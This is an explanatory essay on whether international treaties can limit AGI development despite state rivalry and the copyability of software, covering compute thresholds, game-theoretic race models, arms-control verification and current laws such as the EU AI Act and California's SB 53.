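# International rules for AGI: the problems of rival states and copyable software

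## The two objections and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best human experts in nearly every field. A disaster caused by either could spread beyond the country that built it, so researchers and officials have proposed international rules: common safety standards, caps on how large a system anyone may train, or outright bans. Current treaty drafts, such as the one in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, mostly aim at superintelligence. Critics argue that no such rules can work, for two main reasons.

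One is rivalry between states:

- R1. States run competing political, military and economic programmes, and AGI would bring an advantage in each.
- R2. A state that limits its own AGI work while a rival carries on loses ground that it may never recover.
- R3. Rival states will therefore not accept the same limits.
- R4. Limits that leave out even one capable state do not remove the danger.
- Conclusion: international rules cannot control AGI.

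The other is the nature of software:

- S1. Controls on nuclear and chemical weapons work, so far as they do, because making these weapons takes scarce materials and large plants, which inspectors can find and count.
- S2. AGI is software. A small group can develop it with ordinary equipment, and anyone who has the finished file can copy it.
- S3. Inspectors therefore cannot tell whether a state is keeping a limit on AGI.
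- S4. States will not keep to a limit that they cannot check on one another.
- Conclusion: international rules cannot control AGI.

R3 does not follow from R1 and R2 alone. R2 describes a state that holds back by itself, whereas under a treaty each side holds back in exchange for the other doing the same. A government that fears losing a race has as much reason to want limits on its rival as to refuse them for itself. Whether the exchange appeals to it depends largely on whether it can check that the rival is complying. The argument from rivalry therefore depends on S3, the claim about inspectors.

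S2 has a different weakness. It claims that AGI is both cheap to make and cheap to copy, but the AI of the 2020s is expensive to make, even though it is cheap to copy.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Nearly all such models are neural networks, which are very long calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the model at first produces nonsense. The developer feeds it text in small pieces, called tokens, and has it predict each next token. An algorithm measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes the change. This repeats over trillions of tokens. In later stages the model practises tasks such as programming or mathematics, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good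 answers. The whole process, called the training run, uses chips, data and algorithms to produce a file of weights.

Compute is the processing power that trains or runs AI, and the chips that supply it. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for the main stage is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

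because each token costs about two operations per weight to make the prediction and about four more to correct it. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. The run comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. One such chip would need about 475 years; ten thousand of them, wired together, would need about 17 days. The largest training runs are well beyond this example.

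Running the finished model takes far less compute than training it. At two bytes per weight, the file in the example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a single server with eight H100s can run it. Whoever has the file can use the model without repeating the training. Running millions of copies at once, as a state would want to do to replace much of its workforce, still takes large data centres. S2's claim about copying is therefore true of present models. Its claim about ordinary equipment is false of training them, which is why compute has become the most popular point of control in recent proposals.

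### The early statements

Both objections appear in an early essay, *Accelerating AI*, by McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University. McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called for "relinquishment", or giving up the technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis wrote that this could not work "in a world of competing sovereign states" because AI brings military advantage. McGinnis argued that if the United States gave it up, rogue nations would have more reason to develop it, and that a global agreement would meet the same obstacles that nuclear disarmament had met in Iran and North Korea.

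The next argument was that AI software is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes relatively few technologies and a lot of infrastructure. AI can be developed in many ways, colleges can afford the research, and it "can be done in a garage". Verifying a treaty was therefore "a nonstarter", and even a single government would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents. McGinnis instead wanted the US government to award research grants, on the model of the National Institutes of Health, for "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide by itself to harm people.

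Later critics tend to omit two details. McGinnis limited the verdict to "current technology and current geopolitics". McGinnis also did not believe S1, and considered international institutions unable to verify a nuclear ban either. Anyone who argues that treaties can control nuclear weapons but not AI is making a different argument from McGinnis's.

In *Singularity Rising*, the economist James Miller (2012) put the rivalry objection in terms of game theory. He compared the race to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In passages that Miller reposted in the discussion under an online essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an imaginary US president addresses the generals. In one speech, the Chinese programme consists of "only twenty software engineers", so spies are unlikely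 to infiltrate it. The president considers mutual monitoring, decides that both sides would cheat, and orders the American team to proceed quickly. In another speech, the Chinese programme is large enough that spies have located it, and the president orders the air force to bomb it.

The speeches are fiction and don't show what governments would do, but the difference between them matters. Monitoring is hopeless in Miller's first case because the programme is small, while in the other case the programme is big and spies find it. Later writers have also disputed the game itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back so long as it trusts the other to do the same.

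Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also argued that a ban would fail whether it came before or after an "AGI Sputnik" moment. They named this moment after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and defined it as a technical achievement that makes it broadly evident to the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. Both were then developing OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, so they had a stake in the answer.

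Before the moment, a ban has too little support. Early AI brings large economic benefits, and if one country slowed down, others would speed up to collect them. Legislators also couldn't define what they were banning, because no clear line separates AGI from "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task. Goertzel and Pitt mention a workshop where a dozen AGI experts tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt also ask how a government would stop a hedge fund's programmer from slipping better machine-learning code into a trading system. After the moment, the value of AGI is obvious, some countries keep developing it, and the technology advances faster than diplomats can negotiate. A ban that members systematically violated might be worse than none, since it would shift the work to "rogue nations" with less interest in ethics.

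This is the best of the early arguments, and it depends on how the time from the Sputnik moment to AGI compares with the time from the first talks to a working treaty. Goertzel and Pitt allowed that a ban might be feasible if severe technical bottlenecks made the first period long. They did not consider that governments might act on something short of a Sputnik moment, or might develop ways to carry out inspections before agreeing to a treaty. Their problem of definition is also less severe than it looked, because a rule can count arithmetic instead of testing for intelligence. A compute threshold does this by setting the amount of training compute above which a rule applies, though compute is only a rough stand-in for capability. However, the Sputnik moment may be harder to recognise than they supposed. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites Sputnik itself, and the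 surprise over the cheap and capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence that great powers can misjudge a rival's progress.

### The debate in 2015, and Shulman's replies

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the full range of proposals in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* and accepted most of the critics' points. Following McGinnis and Miller, they judged AGI much harder to detect than nuclear technology. They wrote that "the non-cooperation of even a single nation might lead to catastrophe" (R4), and that limits in one country might lead others to speed up. They also raised a problem that neither objection covers, which is that rules need researchers' support, or developers will follow the letter of the law and ignore its purpose.

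Yet they were "generally supportive of regulation", while admitting that they did not know which approach would work best. Their reasons were that states have brought many technologies under international regulation, and that an AGI arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. The second reason shows only that successful regulation would be valuable. A better reason is the survey's passing remark that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect.

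Carl Shulman had by then answered the objections differently. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) noted the standard complaint that regulation fails because jurisdictions compete, and set out to show how AI differs from the nuclear case. A later abstract by Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argues that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because merely developing a very advanced system exposes every state, including the one that builds it, to an accident or to domination by whoever comes first. It also argues that AI would be harder to control, because the work needs only skilled people and hardware, so a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers.

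Shulman's more original idea was that AI could do some of the inspecting. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes states that can copy software versions of human minds whose loyalty they have tested. Each party to a treaty would contribute copies of minds it trusted to joint inspection teams, and each team member could raise the alarm independently. The teams could go anywhere and report violations without revealing other secrets, because they could send out only short, public messages and their operators would regularly return them to an earlier saved state. The 2011 abstract by Shulman and Armstrong describes a rougher version, in which some powers gain a decisive advantage from early AI and use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else, rather than agreeing to a treaty with their rivals.

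Nobody has built software copies of human minds. With present-day models, the scheme would work only if each side could trust the model and rule out tampering by the other. Another problem is that inspectors capable enough for the job may arrive at about the same time as the systems they are supposed to police. The scheme still weakens S3, which assumes that inspection methods stay fixed while everything else about AI improves.

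### What deep learning changed

Most of these authors thought that hardware was plentiful and ideas were scarce. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited estimates of the human brain's capacity of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and noted that the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached 10¹⁶. If hardware was already about good enough, only the software was missing, and by the time somebody wrote it there might be a "computing overhang", meaning enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AGIs. Goertzel and Pitt similarly urged developers to build AGI soon, before there was enough infrastructure for careless groups to build it by "brute force". On this view, it was reasonable to guess that AGI could be built in a garage or by a team of twenty.

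The estimates are for running a mind, and the early authors did not foresee how much hardware training one would take. Leaving aside differences in numerical precision, that 2012 supercomputer, working at full speed, would have needed about 19 years for the training run in the example above. A later literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, lists ten proposed routes to advanced AI, from new mathematical insight to the simulation of brains. It reports that recent attention has gone mostly to one of them, scaling, which means applying more compute and data to existing methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) accordingly examines the case in which AI development relies on "thousands of highly specialized chips".

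The change in who develops AI also matters. Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) still described AI research and development as "Discreet, Diffuse, Discrete, and Opaque". According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, Scherer also argued that the growing role of large companies and governments could make regulation possible. This has proved true of frontier training. But McGinnis may still be right that there are many routes to AI. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and a new method might reduce it suddenly, so S2 is now a forecast about AI rather than a fact about it.

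### Uniform law, shared limits and checking

People who say that international rules for AGI are infeasible may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

They may mean that countries will never all have identical AI laws. This is almost certainly true, because the United States, China and the European Union disagree about privacy, censorship, liability and the role of the state, and no treaty will change that. But a limit on dangerous development needs only a few shared prohibitions or caps that every party accepts and implements through its own law. Each country can decide the rest for itself. Even these shared rules may treat parties differently, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does by recognising five members as nuclear-weapon states and forbidding the rest to acquire nuclear weapons.

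Critics may instead mean that rival states will not accept any shared limit. They would then have to show that no limit, however narrow, would leave each side better off than an open race. R1 and R2 do not show this, and Shulman and Armstrong's point that the builder is also at risk counts against it. The claim could still be true. If leaders think the danger is slight, or expect to win, there may be nothing to trade, and no inspection technology would help, because verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", as an analysis in the online journal War on the Rocks puts it.

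States might also agree on a limit and then be unable to check it. Baker warns that this problem might make agreements infeasible even where states could settle on the rules. The evidence here is mostly technical, and part of it concerns what inspectors can see and what they can conclude from it. Sarin has no civilian use, as Uppsala University (2026) notes in a comparison with arms control, but a cluster of AI chips may be training a medical model, so finding the chips does not establish a violation. The evidence also concerns how soon inspectors can detect a breach. Shulman and Armstrong observed that other states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty afterwards, whereas a state that secretly reached a runaway advance in AI might be able to withstand any later sanctions. Inspectors would have to detect such a breakout within the response window, the time that others have to act before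 it becomes decisive.

Critics do not always keep these claims apart. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are as sceptical as McGinnis, but they write that China has "a strong preference for international arms control on AI technologies", because its leaders expect the United States to obey the rules and intend to break them. They compare this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. If they are right, R3 is wrong as it stands, because the rival would sign willingly. Their case against a treaty then depends on whether other states could detect the cheating in time and respond.

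## Why rival states race, and when they would accept limits

Whether rival states would accept a shared limit depends on what each expects to gain by racing, what it fears losing, and what it thinks the other will do. A simple game theory example shows how these factors interact.

### A race between two states

Two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets R, the value of ordinary AI and a stable balance of power. A state that races alone gets W if it succeeds. With probability p it instead loses control of its system, and the catastrophe costs both states D. Racing against a restrained rival therefore pays when

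(1 − p)W − pD > R.

Let W = 10, D = 10 and R = 6. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the real ones. The left side equals 10 − 20p, so racing is the better choice only if p is below 0.2.

The full game needs two more payoffs. Suppose that a state which holds back while its rival races gets nothing if the rival succeeds. Suppose also that two racing states each have an even chance of winning, with the same overall risk p. A state's payoffs are then:

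| What happens | Payoff | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 10 − 20p | 8 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both race | 5 − 15p | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| It holds back alone | −10p | −1 | −3 |

At p = 0.1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 8 rather than 6 if the rival holds back, and 3.5 rather than −1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 3.5 each, although both would get 6 if they both held back. This is the prisoners' dilemma that Miller described. At p = 0.3, racing against a restrained rival brings 4 rather than 6, so a state does best to hold back if it expects the rival to hold back, and to race if it expects the rival to race. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 64%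 likely to do the same.

The turning point is p = (W − R)/(W + D). Raising D from 10 to 30 lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, so a worse catastrophe makes racing less attractive. Lowering R from 6 to 3 raises it from 0.2 to 0.35, so a state that expects a treaty to keep it in second place will run more risk than one that expects to do well under the treaty. Each government acts on its own estimate of p. If the turning point is 0.2 and one government estimates p at 0.1 and the other at 0.3, the first will race whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, will race too.

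Governments may also overestimate W. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike on a nuclear power reliable or provide a perfect defence against its missiles, so even a state far ahead in AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In another chapter, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the size of the prize and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

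*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a fuller version of the game. It sets the risk of catastrophe at 15% for a state that races and varies four other things: the harm a catastrophe would do, the gap between leader and laggard, the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Both states race when the harm is low, and the temptation is greatest when they are level. Both pause when the harm is very high. At levels in between, a joint pause depends on trust in some cases, while in others the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller winner's advantage and moderate uncertainty each make a joint pause easier to sustain.

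Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They expect it to grow because experts and the public are increasingly worried, but opinion polls and open letters are weak evidence of what heads of government believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The example above shows one way this can happen. If the rival is certain to race, a state bears the expected loss pD whether or not it races, so increasing D doesn't change its choice. This is a strong argument against holding back alone, as is the American Enterprise Institute's complaint, which Roussel and colleagues quote, that a unilateral moratorium would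 "hand an enormous advantage to China". Like R2, these arguments don't cover a reciprocal limit.

### What rivals know about each other

So far p has been a given. In practice developers choose how much risk to run, because precautions take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

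When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by about ε/n, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with µ, which measures how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety.

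Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability and where they know everyone's. For µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

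Knowledge makes things worse here because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

In that model the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in a race between two states. A number m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead counts. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 95% of the time at m = 6. They found that more decisive races are generally more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities can either raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut corners when they learn they are close. In the high-enmity case they plotted, public knowledge was safer below about m = 6 and more dangerous above it. Risk is also higher if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well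 as the winner's, which seems likely with advanced AI.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give fit this pattern. Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival had got ahead, and Washington sped up its own delayed satellite project. In the missile race, the Soviet Union hid its real numbers and boasted. The United States believed it was far behind, and had built 40 intercontinental missiles by the time it learned, in 1961, that the Soviet Union had four. But there is only one example for each combination of gap and secrecy, so these cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. If the theory is right, the present race is worrying. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and anyone can compare the public models.

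In these models, which seem to count against inspections, each side sets its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other over time and can stop for good at any moment. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does, so a firm can stop safely if its rival sees it stop at once. If the rival finds out too slowly, both firms may race forever. The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, racing and stopping are both possible, and with a great deal of trust, two rational firms rarely race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

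A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If a firm can hide its internal progress for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both papers are about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results may apply to the United States and China.

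These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Learning how capable a rival is can make a race more dangerous, but learning quickly whether the rival has stopped usually makes restraint easier. Inspectors should therefore ideally report whether a state has stopped without revealing how capable it is.

### Openness that proves compliance and exposes secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare. A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The other side would spot any cheating at once and respond, so neither would have to trust the other. States rarely offer such access because the inspectors would also see things that could help their own government in a war.

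In the model, one state could arm itself and another monitors it. The monitoring state needs enough access that the first would not gain by arming secretly. But more access also gives the monitoring state a greater military advantage, and above some maximum level it would do better to use what it has learned to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum access needed is below this maximum. The minimum is higher if cheating could succeed quickly or bring large gains, and the maximum is lower if the inspected sites hold many other secrets. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

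Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several arms races. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both concealed his weapons programmes and protected him. At the same time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would find out how low its stocks were.

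The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was more successful. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. Negotiators later agreed on narrower access, and the United States devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Three cases are too few to show how often the trade-off prevents agreement, although Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Their claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if its regime had been safe is plausible but impossible to test. The missile treaty is the most useful case for AI, because better instruments and procedures made a deal possible between states that were still rivals.

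In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extended this research to technologies with both civilian and military uses. In their chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would need a lot of access because military and civilian AI look alike, and that access would expose a lot because AI runs through the whole economy and the armed forces. They therefore reject the popular idea of an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but they think AI inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. The collection's editors report that the contributors broadly agreed that traditional arms control is "ill-suited for AGI".

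Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". It would set standards that make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or technical watermarks. Companies would join to keep their access to valuable markets.

Their objection is strong against limits on military AI, where inspectors must tell military uses from civilian ones, but weaker against a cap on all large training runs, whatever their purpose. To enforce such a cap, inspectors mainly need to know how much compute a developer used, although the data centres they visit may still hold military and commercial secrets. The cartel would also do little about loss of control, since a superintelligence labelled civilian could be just as dangerous as a military one.

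### What the governments and their companies want

American policy documents treat AI as a contest to win. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 made it policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, for both competitiveness and national security. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for less regulation, faster construction of data centres, wider use of AI in the armed forces, and exports of American AI to allies. It also aimed to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI.

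China's State Council published its main AI plan in 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, modernise industry, share technology between civilian and military programmes, and use AI in public security. The "AI Plus" directive of 2025 added targets for spreading AI through the economy and public services. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China wants other countries to adopt its cheaper, open models, while American export controls block its access to the most advanced chips.

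These aims support R1, the premise that AGI would bring an advantage in every field of competition. They do not show that a limit on superintelligence would be unacceptable, because both states could put AI into factories, armies and exports without building superintelligence. But officials may regard any cap on the most capable AI as a loss of power. Trump, for example, has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins".

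Beijing has another reason for suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but also wanted to keep the chip controls and slow China's progress. China's state-run *Global Times* called this a "Cold War playbook". In the example's terms, combining a limit with measures to hold China back lowers China's R, which weakens its reason to accept the limit.

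Private laboratories also race one another within each country. In China, the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others compete for customers, researchers and capital. A company keeps the profits from a lead but bears only part of the damage from a disaster, so it may race at a level of risk where its own country would prefer restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement was "very hard" to get.

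A government can end the domestic race by law, but nobody can do that for the international one. Each race is also used as an excuse for the other. Abiri says companies and officials cite the foreign rival as a reason to remove safety rules at home, and quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri replies that leads in AI disappear within months, so a country that gives up its safeguards gains little lasting advantage. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), by Leicht and Singer, two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht warns that a slowdown coordinated among companies would leave almost as much risk if even one major developer refused to join, and that antitrust law might be used to stop the others from cooperating.

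### Whether a limit needs trust

Amodei's proposal divided analysts in September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Pessimists could cite both governments' reactions. Trump said that regulation would help China, and China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The United States was accusing China of extracting capabilities from American models, and China was accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", but thought the two leaders could usefully acknowledge the risks to both countries. Dodge and Hochberg were also pessimistic, predicting that China would sign a treaty and then break it.

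The pessimists' case is stronger than a list of grievances suggests, because distrust makes limits harder to agree on in two ways. Each side wants intrusive inspections because it doubts that the other will comply, but refuses to accept them itself because it suspects the other's inspectors of spying.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering, accepts that the distrust will last and proposes a pact that allows for it. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in the use of compute. When these signs showed that capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development.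 They would not try to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. Verification could be imperfect, as long as it made cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement was the better choice.

The payoff example shows how this could work even in a prisoners' dilemma. At p = 0.1, a state gets 8 if it cheats without being noticed and 6 if it complies. If the rival notices early and resumes its own programme, both states are racing again and the cheating state gets 3.5. Complying is therefore the better choice if the chance of early detection exceeds about 44%. That threshold rises to about 70% if winning is worth 12 instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the rival notices before the cheating state has gained anything, so detection after the response window has closed does not count.

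Under Wagman's pact, states would therefore have to trust their means of detection instead of the rival's word, but some of the proposed warning signs would be hard to detect from outside. A large increase in compute may be visible, but AI doing AI research happens inside laboratories, where inspectors would need the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman found states reluctant to give. Singer also considers verification tools essential where trust is scarce, and calls the science behind them "nascent".

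Political positions may change faster than the technology. Singer thinks that Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects its rivalry with Washington rather than a permanent view, and that it may change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This forecast is a guess, but it concerns the estimate of p, the belief that matters most in the example. A higher estimate in Beijing would make a pact more likely only if Washington also took the danger seriously. Uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also enable arms control between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

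## What governments and companies have accepted so far

Rival states already have some rules for AI, which help test the claim that they will never accept common ones. National laws are the most binding, because a regulator or court can punish a company that breaks them. Most international steps are declarations or agreements to talk.

### National laws with compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold,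 and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing one. These duties have applied since August 2025. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and provide the state with summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

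President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the weights, and their safety test results. Anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and capacity. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule for regular reporting.

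Ten thousand H100s, each running at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier, would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. The revoked order's cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s at their theoretical peak. At the assumed rate, a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duty | Check on the reported figure |
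|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report incidents | No required audit; protection for whistleblowers |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological models | Report training, security and test results | None beyond the company's own report |

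All three rules let developers calculate their own compute, either with a rule of thumb based on weights and tokens or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. A regulator with the records could compare the two results. But the AI Act provides for no routine inspection of data centres, and California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual outside audits. These arrangements may be good enough for a company that depends on its reputation and fears that employees will go to the press, but they would be a poor basis for a treaty, where the party reporting the figure might be a government with a strong motive to hide it.

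None of these rules prohibits training a larger model. The AI Act exempts AI for military, defence and national security purposes, and most research and development before a model goes on the market. A government could therefore build a superintelligence for its armed forces without breaking the Act. SB 53 covers some internal use, but requires only a summary of the risks.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and all providers must follow the state's content rules. The measures have no compute threshold and don't apply to models that developers don't offer to the public. So far, the great powers have not adopted identical AI laws, as some critics predicted.

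The European and American rules share a unit of measurement, which gives legislators a workable answer to Goertzel and Pitt's problem of definition. That answer has not been seriously tested, because a company has much less reason to dispute a definition that triggers paperwork than one that stops its work. The AI Act also applies to foreign developers that put their models on the European market, so one jurisdiction can influence companies in others without a treaty. It does not cover models that developers choose not to offer there, and following the detailed guidance is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but Meta refused.

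### Conventions, panels and a proposed world organisation

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only legally binding multilateral AI treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, and it opened the convention to non-members in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Israel and the EU have signed, but China has not. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

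Parties to the convention promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI. Each party decides how to apply those duties to private companies. The convention excludes national defence and much research, and parties may exempt their national security work. Parties report to a conference of their own members, and there are no inspections. The convention would do almost nothing to slow the development of AGI, even if every state joined.

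China and the United States have both signed weaker texts. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, they, 26 other countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration doesn't commit its signatories to any limit, but it shows that both governments were once willing to describe the danger in the same words. That is relevant to the payoff example, where the estimate of risk mattered so much.

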